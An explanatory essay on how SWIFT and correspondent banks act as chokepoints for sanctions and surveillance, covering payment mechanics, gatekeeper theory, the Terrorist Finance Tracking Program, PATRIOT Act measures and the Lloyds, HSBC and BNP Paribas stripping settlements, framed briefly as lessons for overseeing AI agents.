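# Protocol chokepoints and the oversight of interacting AI agents: lessons from SWIFT and correspondent banking

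## How payments cross borders and what makes a chokepoint

Most cross-border payments depend on a few private institutions, namely correspondent banks and SWIFT. Correspondent banks hold accounts for foreign banks and make payments on their behalf. SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a bank-owned cooperative in Belgium that carries payment instructions between banks. Governments use this dependence to enforce sanctions (legal bans on dealing with named people, firms or countries) and anti-money-laundering rules. A hub of this kind is a chokepoint because a government with authority over it can shut an opponent out of the network and learn from the traffic who is paying whom.

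As AI agents spread, people have begun to ask whether similar hubs could help oversee them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools or other systems. An agent reordering office supplies, for instance, might check the stock in a database, compare prices on several websites and place an order. An agent protocol is a shared set of rules for the messages that agents exchange with tools, users or other agents. It lets programs from different firms work together, much as a common message format lets a bank in Kenya instruct a bank in New York.

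### A payment from Nairobi to Hanoi

Suppose an importer in Nairobi owes a supplier in Hanoi 100,000 dollars for rice. The importer banks with a Kenyan bank and the supplier with a Vietnamese one. Neither bank can simply join the American payment system, because few central banks admit a bank that has no physical presence in the country (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023, *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*). So each bank keeps dollars with a bank in New York, the Kenyan bank with Bank A and the Vietnamese bank with Bank B. The New York banks are the correspondents, and the foreign banks are their respondents.

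The Kenyan bank calls its account at Bank A a nostro account (Italian for "ours") and records it as an asset. Bank A calls the same account a vostro account ("yours") and records it as a liability, because it owes the Kenyan bank that money. The table follows the 100,000 dollars through the books, with invented balances and no fees.

| Account | On the books of | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
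| Importer's dollar account | Kenyan bank | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| Kenyan bank's account | Bank A, New York | 5,000,000 | 4,900,000 |
| Bank A's account | Federal Reserve | 900,000,000 | 899,900,000 |
| Bank B's account | Federal Reserve | 700,000,000 | 700,100,000 |
| Vietnamese bank's account | Bank B, New York | 2,000,000 | 2,100,000 |
| Supplier's dollar account | Vietnamese bank | 40,000 | 140,000 |

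The importer starts by giving the Kenyan bank a transfer order with the supplier's name, bank and account number. The bank already has the importer's papers on file. It can refuse the order or ask to see the invoice first. If it is satisfied, it takes 100,000 dollars from the importer's account.

The Kenyan bank then sends Bank A a SWIFT message. The classic format for a customer's transfer, the MT103, has separate fields for details such as the date, the currency and amount, the paying customer and the receiving customer. SWIFT's data centres pass on the message, including the customers' names, and the US Treasury has obtained part of this traffic since 2001. SWIFT can disconnect a bank, which stops all of that bank's SWIFT messages, including those for legitimate payments, but it does not decide whether this importer may pay this supplier.

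No money has moved between banks yet. Bank A reads the message, compares the names with the sanctions lists and, if it finds no match, takes 100,000 dollars from the Kenyan bank's account. If the supplier is on a list, Bank A may have to block the payment. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions, defines blocking a payment as accepting the funds and then freezing them. The importer has then paid, the supplier has received nothing, and the money stays in New York until OFAC takes further action.

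Bank A then settles the payment over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's transfer system, which moves 100,000 dollars from Bank A's balance at the central bank to Bank B's. To make the transfer, Fedwire needs only the names of the two banks and the amount, though the instruction can also include the customers' details. The Federal Reserve's main power at this stage is deciding who may hold an account with it. Bank B now has the money and the customers' names, and either it or the Vietnamese bank can still stop the payment. Bank B screens the names again, credits the Vietnamese bank's account and sends a SWIFT message to Hanoi. The Vietnamese bank then makes its own check and credits the supplier.

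The money that passed between the banks never left the United States. American law bears on a sale of rice from Vietnam to Kenya because the parties chose to trade in dollars, and their banks' dollars are entries on books in New York. If both foreign banks had kept accounts with Bank A, it could have settled the payment by changing two entries on its own books, and it would have been the only American bank to see the payment and decide whether to allow it. The chain is longer when a small bank has no New York account and pays through a larger foreign bank that has one. The larger bank adds a fee and also sees the payment.

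### Messages, clearing and settlement

The example involves three operations, and the history of sanctions is hard to understand without distinguishing them. Messaging is sending the instruction to pay. Clearing is sorting the instructions and calculating what each bank owes. Settlement is the transfer that discharges the debt. Fedwire settles payments one by one. The Clearing House Interbank Payments System (CHIPS), a private system in New York that began in 1970, clears payments by offsetting them: if Bank A owes Bank B 70 million dollars and Bank B owes Bank A 65 million, Bank A only has to transfer 5 million dollars.

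SWIFT only carries messages. It holds no funds, manages no accounts and settles no debts (Scott and Zachariadis, 2012, *Origins and Development of SWIFT, 1973–2009*). The banks that planned the system chose this limited role. Schenk (2024), in *Moving Money*, found in bank archives that Dresdner Bank proposed building a clearing system alongside the messaging system at a planning meeting in December 1970, but most of the other banks preferred to treat the two problems separately.

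That decision shaped who oversaw the new network. Central banks cared about settlement because a bank that fails partway through a payment can cause others to fail, and they had less reason to help design a network that only carried instructions. In the same month, a legal adviser at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York urged central banks to take an interest in the commercial banks' plans. Schenk reports that an expert at the Bank of England replied, in effect, that the commercial banks could work things out on their own. Since the late 1990s, the Belgian central bank has overseen SWIFT together with other large central banks, but it does not regulate SWIFT as a payment system. According to Cipriani and colleagues, this oversight works mainly through cooperation and moral suasion.

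Because SWIFT carries payment instructions and correspondent banks move the money, a government that wants to isolate a foreign bank can apply pressure in two places. If SWIFT disconnects the bank, a correspondent may still be willing to move its money, but the instructions have to travel by a clumsier route, such as encrypted telegrams or email. If the correspondents close its accounts, the bank can still send messages, but nobody will pay out the dollars. Nölke (2022), in *The weaponization of global payment infrastructures*, describes a rough division of tasks between the European Union and the United States. The EU has the firmer hold on SWIFT, which is in Belgium, and the US has the firmer hold on CHIPS and the most important correspondents. These roles overlap, since Washington also has some leverage over SWIFT and Europe has correspondents of its own.

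### What banks check, and whom

Sanctions screening compares the names in a payment or customer file with official lists. Software flags exact and near matches, and an employee then checks whether each flagged name belongs to the listed party or to someone else with a similar name. Screening is fast and fairly cheap, but it works only if the message contains the right names.

Detecting money laundering is harder, because no list exists of payments that come from crime. A bank has to look for conduct that is unusual for the customer, such as a village shop receiving large round sums from a dozen countries, and report its suspicions to the authorities. To know what is normal, the bank checks who the customer is, who owns the business and what the business does.

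In the rice payment, the Kenyan bank has made these checks on the importer, and the Vietnamese bank has made them on the supplier. Bank A has checked the Kenyan bank, including its owners, its supervision at home and the quality of its controls. Bank A also screens the importer's name, but it has normally not investigated the importer. This is consistent with international standards. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989 and that writes guidance on money laundering, expects a correspondent to examine its respondents but not, as a rule, its respondents' customers.

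The reason is largely practical. The importer has no contract with Bank A and has never given it any documents. A large correspondent serves many foreign banks, each with perhaps millions of customers, and it would have to repeat work that those banks already do under their own supervisors. In a chain of three correspondents, all three would have to repeat it. Correspondents therefore rely on the respondent's work, but Cipriani and colleagues describe limits on this reliance. The correspondent must monitor the respondent's payments for signs that its risks have changed, American banks must generally collect information on a payment's origin and recipient, and authorities sometimes hold a correspondent liable for its respondent's violations.

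The controls described so far bind banks within a government's jurisdiction. Secondary sanctions also penalize firms in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned party. If the United States threatens them over trade with a particular country, a German or Chinese bank that finances this trade risks losing its correspondent account in New York, even if the payments are in euros or yuan and no American is involved. Nölke considers secondary sanctions the most powerful weapon available against a country's payments. They are powerful because a bank that needs dollars for most of its customers has a strong motive to drop the few whose business endangers its correspondent account.

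### How SWIFT became the hub

Before SWIFT, banks sent most of their international payment orders by telex, a network of teleprinters. Telex messages had no fixed format, so a clerk had to interpret each order and add the account numbers before a typist could fill in the forms. One cross-border transaction often took more than ten messages, which staff had to authenticate by a laborious procedure. By the late 1960s, banks were following their customers abroad, and the volume of messages was becoming hard to handle.

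In the familiar account, which Cipriani and colleagues roughly follow, European banks created SWIFT because they did not want to depend on an American competitor's private standard. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed a messaging system called MARTI (Machine Readable Telegraphic Input) in 1973 and had tried it with one correspondent, Wilmington Trust, by mid-1974. It then told its other correspondents to adopt the system by 31 March 1975.

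The MARTI ultimatum expired in 1975, two years after SWIFT was founded, so it can hardly explain the founding. Schenk found at least three European plans for a shared network under way in 1969. By 1971, according to Scott and Zachariadis, 68 banks in 11 countries were sponsoring feasibility studies. SWIFT was founded on 3 May 1973, and First National City Bank was itself among the banks that had signed up. MARTI first appears in SWIFT's board minutes in April 1975. Schenk concludes that SWIFT's slow progress created an opportunity for MARTI, but allows that the threat from MARTI may have helped to recruit members. The rival account rests partly on later recollections, and the archival record seems a better guide here.

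SWIFT is usually said to have been founded by 239 banks from 15 countries. Schenk counts 168 that had committed and paid by 1973, so the two numbers may refer to different moments or different degrees of commitment. The first message went out in May 1977. Traffic passed 120,000 messages a day in February 1979, but the switch from telex was slow in places. By October 1985 the Bank for International Settlements, the central banks' bank in Basel, had moved only about 40 per cent of its traffic to SWIFT, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York did not yet have a working connection.

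SWIFT widened its membership in steps, often against resistance. In 1987 the member banks voted to admit securities dealers, exchanges and clearing institutions. They kept out fund managers until 1992, partly because American banks feared losing business to them. Then La Poste, the French post office, asked to use the network for its banking operations, and SWIFT refused, saying La Poste was not a traditional bank. The European Commission pursued the refusal as a breach of competition law. It found that SWIFT "holds a monopolistic position in the market for international payment message transfer", and suspended the case in October 1997 after SWIFT undertook to change its membership rules. SWIFT then had to operate as something close to a public utility, open to any institution that met its criteria. The case was meant to curb a monopoly's power to exclude, but it also led more institutions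 to depend on the same network.

By 2020 SWIFT connected more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and carried an average of 37.7 million messages a day, about 45 per cent of them for payments and most of the rest for securities trading. Its founders wanted to reduce errors and costs, not to build an instrument of control. Scott and Zachariadis argue that the founders pictured a closed society of banks with a common format, and did not have in mind the network effect, by which each new member makes a network more valuable to the others.

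### Hubs, gatekeepers and five conditions

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman built a general theory on cases of this kind. They argue that newcomers to a growing network tend to attach themselves to the members that already have the most connections, and that a service with many users attracts still more. Eventually a few hubs handle most of the exchange. Even users who dislike a hub then find it hard to leave, because a rival has to persuade many users to move at the same time. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency or profit, and states can then use them for their own purposes.

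A state can use a hub to learn what others are doing or to deny them use of the network. The first power, which comes from reading the traffic that passes through the hub, is called the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people can watch everyone else. The second, the chokepoint effect, comes from controlling a hub that most others need. To use either power, the state must have physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, as well as domestic laws and agencies that let it give orders to whoever runs it.

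A state can have one of these powers without the other, as Farrell and Newman show by comparing SWIFT with the internet. Much of the world's internet traffic passes through American companies, which the United States could compel to hand over information. But the United States had few legal tools for making them cut other countries off, and it had publicly committed to an open internet. It therefore had the panopticon effect without the chokepoint effect. With SWIFT it could have both, as long as the Europeans agreed.

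Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whom Farrell and Newman take as their main opponents, expected globalisation to spread power more evenly. They held that global networks have several possible hubs and that lopsided dependence should shrink as new connections fill the gaps. How far the two sides disagree depends on the time span, because Farrell and Newman claim only that hubs are hard to dislodge in the short to medium term and grant that networks may change in the long run. They also leave out markets with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure. Their evidence is two case histories, which they call a plausibility probe. These cases show that the mechanism exists, but not how often hubs form or how long they last under pressure.

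A theory of hubs explains why a state would want to act through SWIFT or Bank A, but it explains less about whether a private firm will do the job well. Legal scholars had studied that question earlier. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. The standard example is accountants whose clients commit fraud. Kraakman set four conditions. First, the misconduct must be serious, and the practicable penalties on the wrongdoer must be too weak to deter it. Second, the gatekeeper must lack sufficient reasons of its own to step in. Third, the gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of the wrongdoer's wishes or the other providers available. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct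 at reasonable cost.

Bank A meets these tests fairly well for sanctions. The target is abroad, often beyond the reach of American prosecutors, and without a legal duty Bank A would earn its fee by letting the payment through. Bank A can stop the payment, and it can easily detect the target from the names in the message. It does less well on the choice of providers, because a customer it refuses can try Bank C, so the rule works only if it binds every bank that clears dollars. Bank A meets the tests less well for money laundering, because it sees only an importer, a supplier and a sum, and can't tell from the message whether the rice exists.

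*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) raises the more basic objection that gatekeeper liability, which supplements the liability of wrongdoers and their companies, is justified only if the combination deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. That depends on so many complicated conditions that the case is "difficult if not impossible" to make to a wary policy maker. The article is about corporate wrongdoing, where the authorities can usually find and sue the company. They often cannot do this with a sanctioned ministry or an arms dealer abroad, so the objection is weaker there. The concern about cost remains, because a bank that fears a penalty may turn away customers who have done nothing wrong.

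Combining the two theories gives five conditions for a usable chokepoint, though neither Farrell and Newman nor Kraakman sets them out in this form.

- Concentration: most of the traffic passes one point or a handful of them. A rule for one cooperative, or for a small group of New York banks, is far easier to enforce than a rule for 11,000 institutions.
- Visibility: the firm at that point can learn enough about the traffic, at a bearable cost, to tell what the law permits from what it forbids. This joins the panopticon effect to the gatekeeper's need to detect misconduct.
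- Power to refuse: the firm can stop the traffic before the harm is done. Precision matters as well, since Bank A can hold back one payment, whereas SWIFT can only cut off a bank.
- Legal reach: some government has authority over the firm, along with laws and agencies through which to use it.
- Costly alternatives: those whom the firm refuses have no cheap way around it. Lock-in supplies this condition in the theory of hubs, and the wrongdoer's other providers threaten it in the theory of gatekeepers.

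Each of these conditions can be missing while the others are present. In 2004 human rights groups asked SWIFT to remove banks that belonged to Myanmar's military rulers. SWIFT had the technical power to remove them and few serious competitors, but the campaigners lacked legal reach because no EU law required the removal. SWIFT declined in order to stay out of politics. A hub can also act when no law obliges it to. In 2017, after Belgium had barred services to certain North Korean banks under UN sanctions, SWIFT disconnected the country's remaining banks without a legal order, saying only that they had failed to meet its operating criteria.

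The list leaves out Kraakman's first two tests, on the seriousness of the misconduct and the gatekeeper's own incentives. Those tests bear on whether a government should impose duties on a firm, and a firm could meet all five conditions and still be the wrong one to impose them on. A single institution also doesn't have to meet all five. SWIFT is the more concentrated of the two hubs, but it does not judge individual payments. Correspondent banks can read and refuse payments, but there are many of them and each sees only its own share of the traffic.

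## 2001–2009: governments read payment messages and regulate correspondent accounts

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States obtained copies of SWIFT's messages and searched them for people connected to terrorism. Congress also passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the government demand records from any foreign bank with a correspondent account in the United States, take money from that account, or have it closed.

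### How the Treasury searched SWIFT's messages

Cipriani and colleagues recount that on 23 September 2001 the president expanded the list of people and organisations whose assets American institutions had to freeze. Such a list works only against people the government has already identified. SWIFT's messages name both payer and payee, so they could help identify others.

In October 2001 the US Treasury began the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program by sending SWIFT the first of a series of subpoenas (legally binding orders to produce records). Until the end of 2009 SWIFT stored the messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States, according to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022). A US subpoena could reach the American server, in Virginia, so at first the United States could read the messages without European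 consent, although Farrell and Newman treat that consent as necessary for US power over SWIFT.

The subpoenas covered whole categories of messages, defined by type, country and period, and did not name suspects. SWIFT copied these messages into a separate database at the Treasury. Under limits that SWIFT negotiated, analysts could search the database only in terrorism cases, an outside firm audited the searches, and SWIFT's own representatives could stop a search.

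Suppose the police find a bank account number on the phone of a man who was planning a bombing. An analyst enters the number and the evidence that links the man to terrorism. The search returns three transfers. Two are rent, and the analyst closes them after a few seconds. The third came from a charity abroad that nobody had connected with the man, so the analyst writes investigators a summary of it, which the Treasury calls a lead. The analyst can then search for the charity's name, if that search can be justified too.

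### Disclosure, and a treaty with Europe

The New York Times revealed the programme on 23 June 2006. The central banks that oversee SWIFT had known about it since 2002, but considered it outside their role, which was to protect financial stability. Europe's data protection authorities learned of it from the press. In September 2006 the Belgian privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had broken Belgian law, and two months later the data protection authorities of the EU countries jointly reached a similar view. They objected that SWIFT had for years secretly handed over data on large numbers of people who were not suspected of anything, and that no independent European authority could check what happened to it. SWIFT answered that it could not lawfully refuse a valid subpoena and had obtained unusual safeguards. The Belgian commission closed its case in SWIFT's favour in December 2008, after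 SWIFT had made changes.

In June 2007 the Treasury promised the EU in writing that it would use the messages only against terrorism, delete within five years any it had not extracted, and let a person chosen by the EU inspect the programme. The EU chose Jean-Louis Bruguière, a French judge known for terrorism cases. The promises were unilateral, and the Treasury's access still rested on American law.

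On 1 January 2010, SWIFT began to process messages in two zones, one in Europe and one in the United States, and stopped copying messages between European banks to Virginia. The Treasury could no longer obtain those messages by subpoena alone, so it needed a treaty. The European Parliament rejected the first version in February 2010, by 378 votes to 196, and accepted a revised one in July, which entered into force on 1 August.

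Under the agreement, the Treasury normally sends SWIFT a request each month and gives a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks that the request is as narrow as possible, and once Europol approves it, SWIFT must deliver the data. Between December 2018 and November 2021, Europol took about two days over each request and never had to ask for more information. This may be because the supporting papers had improved over the years, partly at Europol's urging. But Europol is an awkward choice to check the requests, since it receives almost half of the leads from all searches. The European Commission insists that Europol keep its work on terrorist threats separate from these checks.

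A second check applies to each search. The software runs a search only if the analyst has entered a link to terrorism. Overseers look at every search within one working day, usually as it happens, and can ask for more justification or block the search. SWIFT appoints some of the overseers, and the Commission appoints at least one.

### What the official figures show

The EU and the United States review the agreement together every few years. The sixth review, which covers December 2018 to November 2021, appears to be the latest they have made public, although they had agreed to hold another in early 2024.

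| What the sixth review counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Monthly requests for data that Europol received | 33 |
| Searches by Treasury analysts | 29,807 |
| Searches that overseers queried | 697 |
| Searches that overseers blocked as too broad | 114 |
| European requests for a search | 508 |
| European requests that produced leads | 262 |
| Leads in answer to those requests | 47,845 |
| Leads that the Treasury sent to Europe unprompted | 10,884 |

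Analysts ran 828 searches a month, down from 1,115 in the previous period, and the Treasury attributes part of the fall to the pandemic. Search requests from European authorities, however, rose from two and a half a month in the agreement's first six months (15 in total) to about 14 a month by the sixth review. This is some evidence that investigators find the data useful, though a request takes them little effort.

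The number of leads is a poorer guide, because a lead describes one transaction. A single report to Europol contained 507 leads. If a suspect received 200 small transfers from a cousin, these could count as 200 leads, even if the police already knew about the cousin. Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement* reported that the Commission, when it adopted the review, credited the programme with "more than 58,000 investigative leads", which is the sum of the last two rows of the table.

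Judging the data's usefulness would require knowing how many investigations would have failed or taken longer without it, which the reviews cannot show. Investigators may use the data only to look for other evidence, not as evidence in a criminal trial, and the Treasury does not track what they find with it. Over the three years, Europol passed on feedback from member states about significant leads in only 15 of the responses. Even an empty search counts somewhat in the programme's favour, since the Commission notes that it may indicate that the target avoids the formal financial system.

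The reviews also contain examples, including cases in which the data filled a gap in an investigation after an attack. These examples show that the programme has helped at times, but they came from the Treasury and the police forces that use it. A joint report by the European Commission (2013) and the Treasury on the value of the data likewise relied on information from the Treasury, Europol and member states. It concluded that keeping messages for less than five years would cause a significant loss of insight into terrorist groups.

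### The privacy objection since 2010

The treaty met part of the 2006 objection, because outsiders now check the searches and Europeans know the programme exists. It did not end bulk data transfers. Officials reply that a search leaves out nearly everyone in the database and that analysts open only a small proportion of the messages. The European Commission's team checked 20 searches and found no breach. In November 2020 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government body, concluded that the programme was thoughtfully designed and protected privacy appropriately, though its staff recommended clearer written guidance and a larger role for privacy experts.

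The Treasury will not publish the number of messages it receives, because it fears that detailed figures would reveal which regions and message types to avoid. Without that number, outsiders cannot compare the size of the intrusion with the results. The five-year limit applies only to messages that no analyst has extracted, and even a message that an analyst opened for a few seconds counts as extracted. The review team received no assurance that the Treasury ever deletes such messages, although the Treasury was working on a technical fix.

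People also have a right to ask whether the Treasury has respected their data protection rights, but not whether their data was in the database. By the end of 2021 nobody had used this right through a European authority, so the reviewers could not tell how well the procedure works. The lack of requests is weak evidence that people are content, because people have no way of knowing whether an analyst has read their payments.

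In October 2013 the European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended after press reports that the US National Security Agency had spied on SWIFT. The reports were based on documents from the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden. The Commission held consultations and kept the agreement. The Treasury has since repeated its assurance that no part of the US government has collected messages from SWIFT in the EU except under the agreement. The assurance does not mention messages intercepted elsewhere, for instance at a bank.

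### How law made the network readable

Farrell and Newman explain the Treasury's power mainly by the shape of the network and the American institutions that could exploit it. In *Constructing a global panopticon*, an essay in the Journal of International Economic Law, Heath (2025) argues that law had already done much to make this power possible. Heath identifies four legal processes that create the conditions for turning a network into a weapon: herding, enclosure, legibility and jurisdictional politics.

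SWIFT's history has examples of herding, enclosure, legibility and jurisdictional politics, in the ordinary sense of those words. The European competition case of the 1990s herded institutions towards one network by forcing SWIFT to admit more of them. SWIFT's rules and contracts enclosed the traffic in a system that one company ran. Standard fields for names and accounts made the messages legible, so a computer could search millions of them, which it could hardly have done with free-form telexes. The dispute over the servers in Virginia was an example of jurisdictional politics.

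If Heath is right, governments can use rules on membership, formats and the location of data to influence how useful a network is for surveillance, long before anyone sends a subpoena. Heath supports this by re-examining SWIFT, a case Farrell and Newman had used, and offers the essay as a proof of concept. The essay therefore explains SWIFT more fully, but it cannot show that the same four processes operate in other networks.

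### Excluding a bank needed a different law

SWIFT handed over its messages under legal compulsion, but it refused to disconnect the Myanmar junta's banks because no law required it to do so. The EU imposed an arms embargo on the country in 1991, froze the foreign assets of people linked to the regime in 2000, and restricted investment in state-owned firms in 2004. Human Rights Watch and other groups argued that the regime could use SWIFT to evade these measures, but, as Cipriani and colleagues explain, none of the measures restricted the banks' access to the network.

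The United States could also exclude a foreign bank without relying on SWIFT. Foreign banks needed correspondent accounts at American banks, and two sections of the PATRIOT Act of October 2001 let the government use that need as leverage.

Section 311 allows the Treasury to declare a foreign bank, a whole country, or a type of account or transaction to be "of primary money laundering concern". The Treasury needs reasonable grounds for this, not a conviction, and it may rely on classified evidence that the bank never sees. It can then choose among five special measures. Four require American banks to keep records or collect information, such as who really owns an account. The fifth bars or restricts correspondent accounts for the target. The Treasury can impose this measure only by formal regulation, which it usually proposes first and completes months or years later. The Treasury was still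 using section 311 in 2025.

Under Section 319, if a criminal deposits $2 million in a foreign bank that has a correspondent account in New York, American law treats the money as if it were in the New York account. With a court's approval, the government can seize $2 million there without tracing a single payment. The foreign bank bears the loss unless it can recover the sum from its customer.

The same section lets the Treasury or the Attorney General subpoena a foreign bank's records about its American account, including records kept abroad. If the bank neither complies nor contests the subpoena in court, the government can notify the American correspondent, which has ten business days to close the account. Because the American correspondent must close the account, the government can enforce the subpoena without sending investigators abroad or persuading a foreign court.

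### Banco Delta Asia, 2005–2007

Banco Delta Asia was a small, family-controlled bank in Macau. On 15 September 2005 the Treasury declared it a primary money laundering concern and proposed to bar it from correspondent accounts. It accused the bank of serving North Korean agencies and front companies for more than 20 years, and of accepting large cash deposits from them, including counterfeit dollars, with little scrutiny. The bank denied knowingly helping to launder money.

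The proposed measure did not yet require anyone to act, and even in its final form it would bind only American institutions. Yet depositors withdrew about a third of the bank's deposits within days. The government of Macau took over the bank's management and froze about $25 million in some 50 accounts with North Korean links. Section 311 does not freeze assets, and the freeze was Macau's decision, although press accounts often attribute it to the United States.

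Banks in other countries then began to drop their North Korean customers. In 2006 Stuart Levey, the Treasury official in charge of financial intelligence, told Congress that about two dozen institutions had reduced or ended this business, including banks in China, Vietnam and Singapore. This was the Treasury's own count, and UN sanctions in October 2006 gave banks a further reason to withdraw. But even a small risk of losing access to dollars could outweigh the income from these customers. Suppose a bank in Singapore earns 200,000 dollars a year from North Korean customers and 50 million from business that needs a dollar account. If keeping those customers creates a 0.4 per cent chance each year of losing the account, the expected loss equals everything the bank earns from them (0.004 × 50 million = 200,000), so it has no reason to find out which of them are honest.

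The political result is harder to judge, because the order of events fits two readings. North Korea stayed away from the talks on its nuclear programme for about a year, demanded its money back, and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. In February 2007 it agreed to shut down its main reactor, and the United States promised to settle the matter of the bank. Supporters of the measure take this as proof that the pressure worked. Critics reply that the measure delayed the talks while North Korea built and tested a bomb.

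In March 2007 the Treasury made the ban on correspondent accounts final and agreed that Macau should release the $25 million. The money was supposed to go to a North Korean account at the Bank of China in Beijing, but the Bank of China refused it. The proposed ban had already scared banks away, and the Treasury's assurances were not enough to bring them back, so the American government spent about three months looking for a bank that would accept the money. In June the funds finally went from Macau through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to Russia's central bank, then to a commercial bank in the Russian Far East where North Korea had an account.

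## 2004–2025: hidden names, large fines and stricter rules for messages and members

A correspondent bank can refuse a payment for a sanctioned customer only if it can identify the customer, and it usually has only the payment message to work from. From the mid-1990s, large European banks sent dollar payments to New York without the names that would have led banks there to refuse them. American authorities made the European banks pay billions of dollars. Banks and regulators changed the messages so that names were harder to leave out. After a theft in 2016, SWIFT began to set security rules for its members.

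### How banks hid their customers

American banks call their sanctions-screening software OFAC filters. When a filter stops a forbidden payment, the bank must block the money if a party to the payment is on the list of those whose assets are frozen. Otherwise it must reject the payment, which means declining to process it. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012), which HSBC accepted as accurate in the case against it, explains these rules.

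Staff at Lloyds TSB, a British bank, got payments past the filters by deleting customers' names, bank names and addresses from the messages. The staff, who worked in Britain and Dubai, called this "stripping", according to the US Department of Justice's *Lloyds TSB Bank Plc Agrees to Forfeit $350 Million* (2009). The Manhattan District Attorney, who settled the case jointly with the Justice Department, said the altered transfers seemed to originate at Lloyds itself. A New York bank that received one therefore had no reason to ask whether Iran was involved.

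Banks in sanctioned countries sent HSBC payment orders with notes such as "do not mention our name in NY". These orders went into a queue, where HSBC employees in Europe removed the references to those banks by hand.

HSBC also used a type of message that omitted the customer. In the rice payment from Nairobi to Hanoi, the Kenyan bank sent Bank A an MT103 naming the importer and the supplier. It could instead have sent the MT103 straight to the Vietnamese bank and asked Bank A, in a separate message, to move the money to cover it. Bankers call this a cover payment. They sent the second message as an MT202, a format for transfers between banks that did not require the customers' names and usually lacked them. Bank A would have seen only that a Kenyan bank was paying a Vietnamese one.

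Cover payments had legitimate uses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, explained in *Due diligence and transparency regarding cover payment messages* (2009) that they reduced costs and avoided delays between time zones. The message between the two foreign banks still carried the names over SWIFT's network, but the correspondent received no copy. The US Treasury might have obtained one, but it had agreed to search SWIFT's messages only in terrorism cases.

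HSBC's American subsidiary had the same difficulty, although it belonged to the same group as the senders. In July 2001 it told the group's head of compliance that cover payments prevented it from checking whether transactions were legal. It repeated the warning until 2006, but the group ignored it. HSBC's European unit feared that full messages would lead to blocked payments and drive away Iranian banks, whose business brought in millions of dollars a year.

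Many of the payments that HSBC disguised were probably lawful. Until 2008, American rules let a US bank pass on certain Iranian payments if it was only an intermediary between two non-Iranian foreign banks. HSBC handled about $20 billion in payments that would otherwise have qualified, compared with $183 million in forbidden payments for Iranian parties. By hiding the details of both, it kept American banks from telling them apart.

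BNP Paribas, a French bank, also removed names, and it placed other banks between itself and its Sudanese customers. According to the US Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*, in August 2005 a senior compliance officer warned colleagues in Geneva about nine Arab banks whose accounts served only to clear dollars for Sudanese banks. This method is harder to stop by improving the messages, because a filter may find only the name of a bank that is not on any sanctions list.

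### What the settlements established

The table lists the main figures from the Justice Department's announcements, including *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*.

| Bank and year of settlement | Period of the conduct | Payments at issue | Financial penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyds, 2009 | 1995 to January 2007 | More than $350 million | $350 million |
| HSBC, 2012 | Mid-1990s to September 2006 | About $660 million | $1.256 billion forfeited and $665 million in civil penalties |
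| BNP Paribas, 2014 | 2004 to 2012 | More than $8.8 billion | $8.97 billion |

HSBC's penalty also covered failures to detect drug money, so it is not comparable with the other two. Its settlement with OFAC, which concerned sanctions alone, was $375 million, and the forfeiture satisfied it. The $660 million comes from a review of the years 2000 to 2006, so it probably understates the amount HSBC had moved since the mid-1990s.

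Lloyds and BNP Paribas each paid roughly as much as they had moved, but prosecutors otherwise treated them differently. Lloyds had ended its Iranian business by 2004, before anyone contacted it, and cooperated fully, so prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after two years if it met their terms. BNP Paribas kept going after its own lawyers told it the conduct was illegal, and some of its Iranian business continued for nearly two years after it began an internal investigation. It became the first global bank to plead guilty to large-scale violations of US sanctions. New York's financial regulator also suspended the bank's dollar clearing for a year in the business lines at fault, which showed that the regulator could restrict a global bank's access to dollars as well as fine it.

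The Manhattan District Attorney uncovered the scheme at Lloyds, which the filters had not caught, while investigating alleged Iranian front organisations, including a foundation that co-owned an office building on Fifth Avenue. By the time of the BNP Paribas settlement, the District Attorney's office had resolved seven large cases since 2009, with forfeitures of about $12 billion. The District Attorney said these cases had fundamentally changed how all banks do business.

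The fines gave banks abroad a strong reason to send honest messages, and many also closed the accounts of customers who seemed risky. But the District Attorney was judging the office's own work, and the settlements cover only the concealment that investigators found, so they don't show how much continued.

### A cover message with names

The banking industry had begun to close the gap before most of these settlements. In 2007 the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, and the New York Clearing House published standards for payment messages. Banks were not to hide information from other banks by deleting it, altering it or choosing a particular message type. They were also to answer other banks' questions about the parties to a payment as fully as the law allowed.

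SWIFT then created a new message for cover payments, the MT 202 COV, which took effect on 21 November 2009. The sending bank must fill its mandatory payer and payee fields with the information from the accompanying MT103. If a mandatory field is empty, SWIFT rejects the message before it reaches the correspondent. Bank A could now screen the importer and the supplier in a cover payment, as it could in an ordinary one.

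This matters most when the sender's country and the correspondent's country have different sanctions lists. A Kenyan bank may lawfully serve a customer whom Bank A must refuse. Under the Basel Committee's guidance, a correspondent may rely on the sender's screening if the law in the correspondent's country allows it, but the correspondent remains responsible if the sender misses a name. A correspondent must always freeze a listed party's assets, but it can check for signs of money laundering after the payment, and check riskier banks in more depth.

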